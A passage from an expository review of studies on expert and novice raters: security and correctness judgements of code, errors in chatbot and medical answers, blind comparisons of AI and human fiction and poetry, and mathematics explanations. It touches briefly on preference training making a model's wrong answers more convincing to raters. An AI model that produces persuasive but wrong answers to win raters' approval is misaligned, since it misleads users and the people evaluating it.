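| Which is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers' security score was only 59.7%, but they were right in 87% of the pairs where they made a choice, so they weren't guessing near-randomly. In most of the other pairs, they thought both programs were equally secure. They reported high or very high confidence in all their security judgements, so they weren't aware of having missed anything.

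A developer who misses a security hole in one of two programs can call a tie if asked only which is more secure. But she will probably choose on other grounds, such as tidiness, if asked which program she would rather use, and the preference data may then teach a model to favor tidiness rather than security.

Some mistakes were unanimous, so a majority vote could not correct them. One task asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". In a comparison of two programs for security, all three preferred the one that passed its input to the operating system's command line, where an attacker could insert their own command, over the safer one that avoided the command line.

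These are failures of skill, because Liu and colleagues told the developers which quality to judge. They don't show a gap between experts and novices, though, because all the raters were practitioners and the researchers did not report whether the more experienced ones did better. The researchers explain the security results by saying that judging security takes specialist knowledge, which would make a general programmer a novice for that question. In the correctness pairs, people had written the correct programs and language models had written the faulty ones, so a developer who recognised the human style could have chosen correctly without finding the bug.

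Liu and colleagues also asked developers which of two programs they would use, without naming a quality to judge by. They had 309 tasks but kept only 145 pairs on which the three developers' preferences didn't conflict. The rest have no answer key, so nobody can say how many of those disagreements came from a missed bug and how many from taste.

### How missed errors change preferences

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether errors change which answer people prefer. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions, such as how to deal with stress, in several ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. Two other kinds were factually correct but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. GPT-4 did not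 always make the requested mistakes, so the researchers checked all the answers and edited them where necessary.

The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones could be absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The novices were 377 American crowd workers, who judged 5,280 pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they judged 200 of the pairs. Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, so their experts were well-educated readers with no particular training in the subjects of the answers.

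Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000. A 100-point lead gives an answer a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in its favor.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
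| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |

According to these scores, crowd workers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, while experts would choose the short correct one 69% of the time. Collecting more votes would make this disagreement worse. When both answers were long, crowd workers still favoured the correct one over the one with major errors, but only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts.

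Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Each cell below shows the crowd workers' score first and the experts' second.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1056 / 1180 | 1045 / 1208 | 1036 / 1109 |
| Correct, short | 963 / 1040 | 983 / 979 | 1007 / 1068 |
| One minor error, long | 1026 / 1090 | 1048 / 1153 | 1019 / 1114 |
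| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 / 1076 | 1002 / 1095 | 991 / 992 |

The crowd workers barely marked faulty answers down for accuracy, which suggests that they missed the errors rather than noticed them and didn't mind. They gave short answers with several major errors an accuracy score of 955, against 963 for short correct answers, which means they had a 51% chance of picking the correct one. They also rated long answers with one error as more accurate than short answers with none. The experts did the same by a smaller margin, so length seems to have influenced even their judgements of accuracy.

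This is good evidence that the crowd workers didn't notice the errors, but weak evidence that they lacked the knowledge to find them. A rater doesn't need a master's degree to doubt that drinking ten cups of coffee is beneficial. The crowd workers also gave answers with bad grammar only slightly lower scores for language, although many of them must have been able to recognise bad grammar. Skimming would explain both results. It would also explain the preference for long answers, because a reader can see how long an answer is without reading it. Wu and Aji headed part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", but their results are at least as much a reason to avoid inattentive raters as untrained ones.

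The experts may sometimes have noticed an error without minding it much. One minor error in a long answer lowered its accuracy score by 90 points but its overall score by only 25. However, each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so chance could easily move its score by 50 points. The reversal between the groups is also less certain than the figures of 58% and 69% make it look, because the experts saw any two kinds of answer paired only about three times, and the 69% depends mostly on how each kind did against other kinds.

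### Medical answers that lay readers trusted

It is much more understandable that lay readers miss errors in medical advice. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied how 300 people reacted to such advice. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, also answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

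Shekar and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes the experiments in more detail. In the first, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, although their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5. In the second, 96 participants rated answers on five-point scales without knowing their source.

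| Source of the answer | Trust | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 3.55 |

The participants trusted the accurate AI answers only 0.2 points more than the inaccurate ones, and they trusted the inaccurate AI answers at least as much as the doctors' answers.

Length cannot explain this, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Ease of reading might explain it, since participants in the first experiment found the AI answers easier to understand. When an American football player asked how to tape his hands, a doctor warned that tape can roll up and cut off circulation, but the reply was full of typos. The AI's reply was tidy and didn't mention circulation. A reader who didn't know about the danger would have little reason to prefer the doctor's reply.

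Participants also rated the inaccurate answers as valid and said they were likely to follow the advice. Someone who noticed a medical error but didn't mind it would be unlikely to do either. This makes the skill explanation more convincing here than for Wu and Aji's crowd workers, although the researchers did not reveal the errors and ask for new ratings.

The answer key has weaknesses. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so some "inaccurate" answers may have contained no definite error. The four physicians checked the AI answers, but the doctors' replies used for comparison had no similar check. Those replies may not have been the doctors' best work either. The psychology news site PsyPost pointed out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily.

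Shekar and colleagues found that experts, too, considered the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', so lay readers who preferred the AI were not necessarily mistaken. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers is more reliable evidence of what lay readers missed.

### Agreeing on the better answer but not on the errors

Raters who miss an error will prefer the faulty answer only if something else about it attracts them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which nothing else did. The study used 70 real questions about medication, nearly all from doctors, that Hannover Medical School's drug information centre had received in 2023. It compared the centre's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Three doctors judged the pairs: a "beginner" with one year of professional experience,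 an "advanced" doctor with four, and an "expert" in clinical pharmacology with 23.

| Evaluator | Preferred the centre's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the centre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, was .943 for which answer was better but only .486 for which answers contained errors. The beginner found no factual error in 38 of ChatGPT's answers but preferred ChatGPT only once, so he must have rejected at least 37 answers in which he had found no such error. The advanced doctor must have rejected at least 45 such answers, and the expert at least 31.

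The evaluators must have had other reasons for these choices. ChatGPT's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words compared with 77, and all three evaluators rated the information in them as poor. They may have found the answers vague or incomplete. They may also have been biased against AI, because the blinding failed. Each evaluator correctly identified at least 69 of the 70 ChatGPT answers as AI-written, and all three were authors of the paper.

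The differences in error counts could be personal rather than due to expertise, because there was only one doctor at each level. The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced doctor did. The evaluators also sometimes counted missing information as an error, so they may have disagreed about what an error is. Krichevsky and colleagues had no independent list of errors to settle this. Even the beginner was a qualified doctor, so the results don't show how a patient would have chosen.

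Some of ChatGPT's errors were serious. It described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a type of insulin, as a painkiller. Newer models probably make fewer such errors than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 did, so these error rates are a poor guide to what raters miss now. The gap between experts and novices could still grow, because the remaining errors may take more knowledge to find. Training on human preferences can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing, which would make them harder for experts to catch too.

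## Blind comparisons of fiction by trained and general readers

A reader who prefers the cliché-filled version of a story hasn't made a factual error, and an expert who disagrees can't prove otherwise with a test. But researchers can study whether trained and general readers each choose consistently, and which features of the writing their choices follow. These comparisons are usually blind, meaning that readers don't know who or what wrote each text.

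Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave trained and general readers the same pairs of passages. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a site for research participants. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total.

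The MFA writers wrote the human passages. For each one, a writer received 20 extracts from a well-known author (such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie), a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. The writer then wrote up to 450 words that followed the summary in that style, with no time limit. The researchers gave the same instructions to the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The resulting passages covered 50 authors and formed 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

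Three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each pair on quality and style. For quality, they chose the passage that was better written overall. For style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation that came closer to it.

| Question | Readers | Odds ratio for the AI passage | Chose the AI passage | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | MFA | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
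| Quality | General | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Style | MFA | 0.16 | about 29% | 0.58 |
| Style | General | 1.06 | about 51% | 0.10 |

These odds ratios exaggerate the preferences because they compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one in the same pair. If 60% of readers choose the AI passage, its odds are 1.5 and the human passage's odds are 0.67, so the ratio is 2.25. The percentages in the table are converted back from the odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers' preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but when judging quality, these readers chose the human passage 73% of the time, or 2.8 times as often as the AI one.

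The general readers' preference for the AI passages on quality was weaker but clear, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The researchers cite a similar result from a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI writing.

### Low agreement and a clear lean

General readers leaned towards the AI passages, even though their kappa of 0.08 is close to what random choices would produce. If every general reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, two of them would agree 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²). That is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be zero. The lean is real because random choices would have split close to 50–50 over the 2,850 quality judgements that general readers made.

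Kappa would be zero if every reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in each pair, and also if 57% of readers always chose it and 43% never did. Both cases produce the same split on every pair, and kappa rises only when readers agree that the AI passage is better in some pairs and worse in others. The general readers made about 18 judgements each, so a researcher could tell the two cases apart by checking whether each reader consistently chose or rejected the AI passage.

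The general readers' actual kappa was slightly above zero, which means their votes split differently on some pairs than on others. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the size of a panel. By this formula, the average of 19 general readers would order the pairs by quality with a reliability of roughly 0.62, compared with 0.68 for three MFA readers. A developer could therefore get a fairly repeatable verdict from a panel of general readers, but on average it would favour the passages that the MFA readers rejected.

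Some general readers may have skimmed. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need three or four minutes to read two 450-word passages. They also asked for two or three sentences of explanation, which probably discouraged random clicking. Random clicking would have moved the share of general readers choosing AI prose towards 50%, making their preference for it look weaker. Skimming could have created some of that preference if AI prose makes a better first impression.

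### Clichés and AI detection

To test whether readers dislike writing that sounds like AI, Chakrabarty and colleagues scored each passage with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages and none of the human ones. Among MFA readers, a rise in the score from 0 to 1 divided the odds of choosing a passage by 6.3 for style and about 7.5 for quality. General readers showed no such drop.

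This result adds little to the first one. Nearly all the AI passages scored close to 1 and nearly all the human passages close to 0, so moving from 0 to 1 is almost the same as switching from a human passage to an AI one. The factors of 6.3 and 7.5 are roughly the reciprocals of the odds ratios, 0.16 and 0.13. They don't show whether MFA readers objected to an AI-like sound or to something else the AI passages had in common.

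The researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each passage. Two of the researchers then separately marked the ones they considered genuine, and they counted only those that both had marked. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the MFA readers' choices. Adding two other features of style raised this to 25.4%, which leaves most of the link unexplained.

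General readers may not have noticed the clichés. Phrases become stale through repetition, so someone who reads little fiction may still find them vivid. This would fit the skill explanation, although the skill these readers lack is mostly a memory of other books. Or they may have recognised the clichés and not minded them, because familiar phrases are easy to read. Underlining the clichés and asking readers to choose again could help separate these explanations, though the underlining would hint at disapproval. In either case, something must have attracted them to the AI passages, whether smooth prose, clear emotion or the clichés themselves.

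A difference in perception is more likely on the style question, because both groups could read the real author's passage, and a reader can recognise a style without enjoying it. MFA readers chose the human imitation 71% of the time, while general readers were evenly split. But one reader may judge style by mood and another by sentence structure, so readers could still have applied different standards.

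General readers and MFA readers may have judged quality by different standards. Both were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. Prompted AI prose tends to be fluent, so general readers who followed the instructions literally had good reason to choose it. MFA readers may have cared more about the quality of the metaphors. In one comparison, two of the three MFA readers objected to the same image of uncooked spaghetti, and two objected to a tarot card that predicts a character's fate.

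### Training the model on one author's books

In the second half of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples). They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to write the passages from their descriptions, leaving out the passages used in the test. Pangram flagged only 3% of the results as AI-written.

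| Question | Readers | Odds ratio after fine-tuning | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | MFA | 1.87 | 27% | 58% |
| Quality | General | 5.42 | 57% | 70% |
| Style | MFA | 8.16 | 29% | 74% |
| Style | General | 16.65 | 51% | 80% |

Both groups now favoured the AI passages. The gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12, so much of their earlier disagreement seems to have been about particular faults in prompted prose. General readers also preferred the fine-tuned passages to the prompted ones, so they must have noticed and cared about some of the changes. Since the same change pleased both groups, general readers probably share some of the MFA readers' standards.

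When judging style, general readers split evenly on the earlier passages but chose the AI imitation 80% of the time on the later ones. They could evidently recognise a close imitation, which suggests that they had missed finer differences between the earlier passages.

The MFA readers' agreement on quality (kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.67, although their overall preference was now mild. They tended to agree on which pairs the AI won and which it lost, as one would expect from people judging each passage on its merits. Their preference for AI on quality, which ranges from 52% to 63% within the margin of error, is much less certain than the general readers'.

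The fine-tuning results rest on only 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones. The researchers regenerated outputs that left out part of the summary, and they used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies. This gave the AI passages an advantage if nobody edited the human drafts in the same way. The comparison with prompted text is also uneven, because prompting covered 50 authors and three models, while fine-tuning covered 30 authors and one model.

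The AI passages beat the human ones on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count combines both groups of readers. General readers outnumbered MFA readers seven to one on each pair, so the count mostly reflects the general readers' preferences.

### Judges who also wrote the human passages

The 28 MFA readers had also written the human passages, though none judged her own work. Unlike the general readers, they had all done the assignment. Someone who has just spent hours imitating an author may notice things about another writer's attempt that a fresh reader would miss, and may also favour solutions similar to her own.

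The writers came from a few programmes, including Iowa, Michigan and Columbia. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect what these programmes teach people to admire, as Bourdieu would have expected.

Loyalty to other writers is a weak explanation for the MFA readers' choices, since they later preferred fine-tuned AI passages to their colleagues' work. Hostility to AI is harder to rule out. If the readers recognised the prompted passages as AI-written, they could have rejected them for that reason, and fine-tuning would have removed the signs they recognised. The doctors in Krichevsky and colleagues' study recognised almost all of ChatGPT's answers, so hiding the author's name is not always enough to blind raters. Editors or critics who had written none of the passages would have made better judges, and asking them to guess who wrote each passage would have shown whether the blinding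 worked.

### A model of each reader's choices

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to infer what individual readers look for. They pooled five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and analysed them in six steps:

1. They measured 17 features of every text. These included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how evenly the text divides its attention between topics, how much its mood varies, and how easily a language model can predict its words.
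2. They added up each reader's scores for each text and rescaled the totals, so that the reader's least favourite text got 0 and her favourite got 1.
3. They paired up texts that the same reader had scored differently. For each pair, they recorded the difference in every feature and which text she preferred.
4. They trained a separate random forest for each reader to predict her preference from those differences. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree sorts pairs by asking questions, such as whether the first text has much longer sentences than the second.
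5. They calculated how much each feature helped the trees to separate the preferred texts from the others. This number is the feature's importance, so each reader ended up with a profile of 17 importances.
6. They used an algorithm to sort the readers into two clusters with similar profiles, without telling it who was an expert.

Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one cluster, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. Creative writing students appeared in both. In the mainly lay cluster, the important features included sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. In the mainly expert cluster, they included the spread of topics, variation in sentence length, the range of rhetorical devices and changes of mood. Marco and colleagues concluded that the idea of a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

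### Whether the clusters reflect readers or texts

The experts and lay readers in these datasets judged different texts on different scales.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 122 film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students | 7-point scales |
| HANNA | 1,056 stories written from short prompts | 10 crowd workers | 5-point scales |
| Confederacy | 65 stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | 10 creative writing students | 10-point scales |
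| PronvsPrompt | 180 film synopses of about 600 words | 6 literary experts | 7-point scales |
| TTCW | 48 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | 7 critics and writers | 14 yes-or-no questions |

The business students, who made up two-thirds of all the readers, preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, while the critics and writers in TTCW preferred it in 2%. However, the students compared AI synopses with lightly edited ones from public film databases, and the TTCW readers compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The human texts were much stronger in TTCW, so the two percentages reveal little about how the readers differ. Lay readers also don't always prefer machine-written text. In HANNA, crowd workers scored the human stories above those of ten older text generators on every criterion.

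The clusters have the same weakness. An 80-word synopsis with sentences of 25 to 28 words has only about three sentences, so any measurement of its rhythm or changes of mood will be rough and predict poorly. The algorithm could therefore give those features low importance for the business students even if the students loved variety.

At least one measurement also went wrong. The average scores for variety of vocabulary in this dataset are negative, which is impossible because the formula divides one count by another. Vocabulary is one of the features that supposedly matter to lay readers.

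The creative writing students' scores are some evidence that the clusters don't only reflect the texts. The students all scored stories from the same collection on the same scale, yet they fell into both clusters. But each student read only 13 stories, which can form at most 78 pairs, and a model with 17 features can easily fit chance patterns in so little data.

Even a reliable importance score would show only how much a feature affects a reader's preferences, not whether the reader likes it. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have the same score for sentence length. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction of each group's preferences from the average features of the texts it favoured.

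A feature can also be important for predicting a reader's choices merely because it accompanies what the reader likes. PronvsPrompt contains synopses by one human writer, the novelist Patricio Pron, and one model, GPT-4. The experts preferred Pron in 87% of comparisons. His synopses vary more in sentence length than GPT-4's and are less cheerful, so either feature would help predict the experts' choices even if they liked him for his irony. His sentences are also longer, averaging 35 words compared with 26, although the researchers associate long sentences with lay taste.

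Even with perfect data, a feature's low importance could mean either that a reader doesn't care about it or that she doesn't perceive it. The regression weights in the lens model have the same ambiguity. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models show associations, not causes, and that establishing causes would require experiments that change one feature while keeping the rest of the story fixed.

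They also describe all the ratings as blind, but some of the business students saw labels identifying the author as human or AI, and others saw every text labelled as AI. The labels affected these students' ratings, which therefore do not reflect the writing alone.

### AI poems and famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. They chose five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Whitman, Dickinson and Plath. For each poet, they also used the first five short poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in that poet's style, whatever their quality. In one experiment, readers guessed which poems humans had written and did slightly worse than chance. In the other, readers rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and wit, and tended to rate the AI poems higher.

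About 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they saw. More experienced readers were no better at guessing the author, but there were so few of them that a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

Porter and Machery proposed that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When readers explained their guesses about authorship, they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense than that the AI poems didn't. The researchers suggested that difficult poems reward close study, but that many people have neither the time nor the interest. This explanation involves both skill and standards, since some readers can't follow a difficult poem and so miss what is good about it, while others might be able to work it out but not want to.

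In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted this explanation but objected to the claim that people can't distinguish the two kinds of poem. One AI poem copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the rest, all but two had a regular alternating beat, and nearly all rhymed in one of two simple patterns. A rule based on rhyme and stanza form would correctly identify about 88% of both the human and the AI poems. These clues were easy to see, but readers apparently had the wrong idea of what AI poetry looks like. Davis expected readers to distinguish the poems very well after seeing five examples of each kind.

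Learning to recognise an AI poem doesn't necessarily make people like it less. Davis thought it was close to objectively true that a real Whitman poem was better than ChatGPT's imitation, because it was richer and more thought-provoking by measures that one could specify. But he also thought it might be perfectly reasonable to prefer the imitation, which was cheerful and shallow. One could use his measures to show that Whitman's poem has more depth, but not that every reader should want depth.

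The choice of poems also favoured ChatGPT. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which most people can't read without help. Davis suspected that more accessible poets, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, would have done better. The experiment had no group of expert readers, so it couldn't compare their preferences with those of general readers. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* thought the preference might be a matter of taste.

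People disagreed with critics about unsigned poems long before computers wrote any. Davis recalls that the critic I. A. Richards, in an experiment described in *Practical Criticism* (1929), gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Many praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, got a cold reception. George Orwell later commented that most of the students would have admired the sonnet if they had known Donne wrote it. If so, even readers who knew which poets to admire had trouble recognising good work without a name on it.

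### Expert and novice ratings of creativity

Psychologists who study creativity also compare trained and untrained judges. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) compares their ratings of poems. In the consensual assessment technique, several judges independently rate the creativity of the same works, each using their own idea of creativity. The technique treats qualified experts as the best judges, so a novice who disagrees with them counts as less accurate by definition. It can therefore measure how much the two groups differ, but it can't explain why.

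Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reviewed research on expert and novice raters and concluded that novices may be poor judges of creativity. They suggested using "quasi-experts", people with some relevant training, as a compromise. For students' short stories, researchers have found a correlation of .71 between experts' and novices' ratings, although novices agreed with one another much less than experts did. The two groups' tastes were therefore far from opposite, and the novices' inconsistency may partly explain why the correlation wasn't higher.

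Visual art provides a clearer case of opposite preferences. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* compared ratings of pictures with the expertise of their makers. Experts gave higher creativity ratings to pictures by more expert makers, with a correlation of .24. Two groups of non-experts gave higher ratings to pictures by less expert makers, with correlations of −.35 and −.28. Inconsistent rating alone would not have made the non-experts' correlations negative.

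The researchers could predict a maker's expertise better by combining the two groups' ratings than by using the experts' alone, because a low rating from non-experts was a sign of a trained maker. The non-experts must therefore have responded to something that distinguishes trained work, though they could have noticed that a composition was unusual without understanding why an expert would admire it.

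## Comparisons of mathematical and programming explanations by experts and students

Mathematicians and students seem to agree fairly well about explanations of mathematics, whereas experts and non-experts sometimes rank pictures in opposite orders. In *Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?*, Evans, Mejía-Ramos and Inglis (2022) had 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates compare ten explanations, two at a time. Each group made 320 comparisons, so each explanation appeared in an average of 64. Both groups judged reliably, and their assessments largely agreed.

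Ten mathematicians wrote the explanations, so the undergraduates probably didn't have to catch many errors. The study is therefore better evidence that students and mathematicians like similar explanations than that students can tell sound explanations from faulty ones.

### How comparative judgement works

Evans and colleagues used comparative judgement, a method of ranking work without a marking scheme. A judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one in answer to a single broad question. After many choices, the researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula to give each piece the score that best fits the judges' choices. The method goes back to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone made use of the fact that people are better at comparing two things than at measuring one. For example, most people can say which of two rooms is hotter, but not the temperature of either.

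Researchers often calculate split-half reliability to find out whether the judges share a ranking. They divide the judges randomly into two groups, fit a separate set of scores to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets. They may repeat this with many random splits and average the results. A result near 1 means the two groups rank the work in almost the same way, and a result near 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

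Assessors can rank answers reliably without measuring their quality. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) gives the example of assessors who count the words in each answer, who would agree almost perfectly.

The method can also increase agreement. Jones and Wheadon (2015) found that students assessed one another's work reasonably well when they compared pieces, but poorly when they judged each piece on its own. Agreement in these studies may therefore look higher than it would have if the same people had given marks out of five.

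### Judging calculus with and without knowing any

*Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2014) compared three groups of judges. First-year mathematics students had 15 minutes to describe the properties of an unusual function on a single page, and the judges then chose which of two answers showed better conceptual understanding. The judges were 193 of the students, about 20 experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), and nine novices (social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus). The analysis covered 168 answers.

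| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One half of the experts and the other half | .86 |
| One half of the students and the other half | .72 |
| Students and experts | .77 |
| Novices and experts | .64 |

The students' ranking matched the experts' (a correlation of .77) slightly better than the two halves of the student group matched each other. This is possible because the .77 is based on scores averaged over each whole group, which contain less noise than scores from half a group. A standard correction for the remaining noise would raise the correlation to about .87, so random error may account for a little under half of the difference between students and experts.

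Noise explains much less of the novices' difference from the experts. The novices' choices fitted a single ranking better than any other group's, with an internal reliability of .97. Correcting for noise in the same way raises their correlation with the experts only from .64 to about .68, a rough figure because the study didn't split the novices into halves. Hiring more social scientists would probably not have brought the novices' ranking much closer to the experts'.

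Still, people who couldn't follow the mathematics came surprisingly close. In interviews, the novices justified their choices only by presentation. One preferred an answer for its clear diagrams and structure while admitting to not really understanding the maths. An expert, by contrast, criticised an answer for claiming that the function was continuous everywhere, when it actually jumps along part of one axis. At x = 2, for example, its value is 4 on one side of that axis and −2 on the other.

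Jones and Alcock suspected that the novices relied partly on length. They used the file size of each scanned page as a crude measure of how much the student had written, and file size correlated at .45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. If length were the only thing the two rankings had in common, they would correlate at about .45 × .45, or .20. The novices probably also picked up on neatness, layout and diagrams.

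These clues worked because students who understood the function tended to write longer, better-presented explanations. A language model can write a long, tidy answer even when the answer is wrong. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, perhaps because they relied on a similar clue that no longer indicated correctness. Novices can therefore agree with experts about students' work and disagree with them about AI outputs without changing how they judge.

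The students could use both kinds of evidence. One preferred the layout of one answer but thought the other was more accurate. Someone in that position might choose one answer when asked which shows more understanding and the other when asked which she likes better.

Knowing some calculus also had drawbacks. One student complained that at least half the answers they read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that the people who wrote those answers would probably mark a correct one as wrong. Students also favored their own work, choosing it in all 29 comparisons where it happened to appear. Jones and Alcock removed these comparisons.

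Students in other subjects also rank work much as their teachers do. *Ask answer assess peer learning from student generated content* reports moderate to strong correlations between students' rankings and staff marks in physics and veterinary medicine.

### How far mathematicians agree about proofs

Students can only agree with "the experts" if the experts agree with one another. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) tested whether mathematicians agree, using nine proofs of one simple result: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each of 38 mathematicians made 20 comparisons, choosing which of two proofs better explained why the result holds.

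The average split-half reliability was .947. Scores from 16 mathematicians in Auckland correlated at .909 with scores from 22 at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and pure and applied mathematicians gave almost the same ranking.

Despite these figures, the fitted scores imply that two mathematicians would agree on about 71% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.41. Chakrabarty and colleagues' MFA readers had the same kappa when they judged the quality of fiction. A ranking based on 760 choices can be very stable even when individual choices vary.

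The proofs also differed greatly in quality. Two of them, a diagram and a computer calculation that only showed solutions close to 1 and 4, were debatable as proofs and scored far below the rest. These two account for about two-thirds of the variance in the scores, so the mathematicians could have disagreed considerably about the other seven without lowering the correlation much. Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement on harder or more specialised proofs.

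### Why students agree with experts more than fiction readers do

The two groups of experts have similar kappas, so mathematicians may agree with each other about proofs no more than trained writers do about stories. The novices in the two fields differ more. General readers of fiction tended to prefer the passages that MFA readers rejected, while students and even social scientists ranked calculus answers broadly as experts did.

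Shared schooling probably explains part of this. Mathematics students learn from mathematicians what a good explanation looks like, but most readers of fiction have never taken a writing course. The social scientists hadn't studied calculus, so calculus lessons can't explain why they agreed with the experts. Years of academic work had no doubt taught them to value a clearly organised answer, though.

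Students can also see some of the errors. The mathematics students' correlation with the experts was .77, compared with .64 for the social scientists, as the skill explanation would predict if knowing calculus helped the students spot false claims. But the mathematics students had also absorbed more of their lecturers' standards, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The range of quality matters too. Answers written by a whole class under exam conditions probably range from confused to excellent, and large differences are easy to see. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, a trained writer and a capable language model followed the same summary, so readers had to rely on finer differences.

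Expert and novice standards may also be closer for explanations than for fiction, because people generally want explanations to be easy to follow. Stewart, Singmann and colleagues found in *Tracking the eye of the beholder* that one group's ratings of explanations strongly predicted how easily another group read them, as measured by eye-tracking. In fiction, a critic may admire a passage that takes effort to read, while a general reader may count the effort against it.

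### When a detailed explanation gets in the way

How easy an explanation is to follow depends on what the reader already knows. Two of the nine proofs in Mejía Ramos and colleagues' study used the same algebra to reach the same result, but one was a brief narrative and the other a more detailed two-column proof. The mathematicians' instructions were to judge how well each proof explained the result, not how a particular audience might receive it. The brief version scored 1.52 and the detailed one −0.18, which gives the brief version an 85% chance of winning a direct comparison. Since the algebra was the same, the gap suggests that the mathematicians considered more than the underlying argument.

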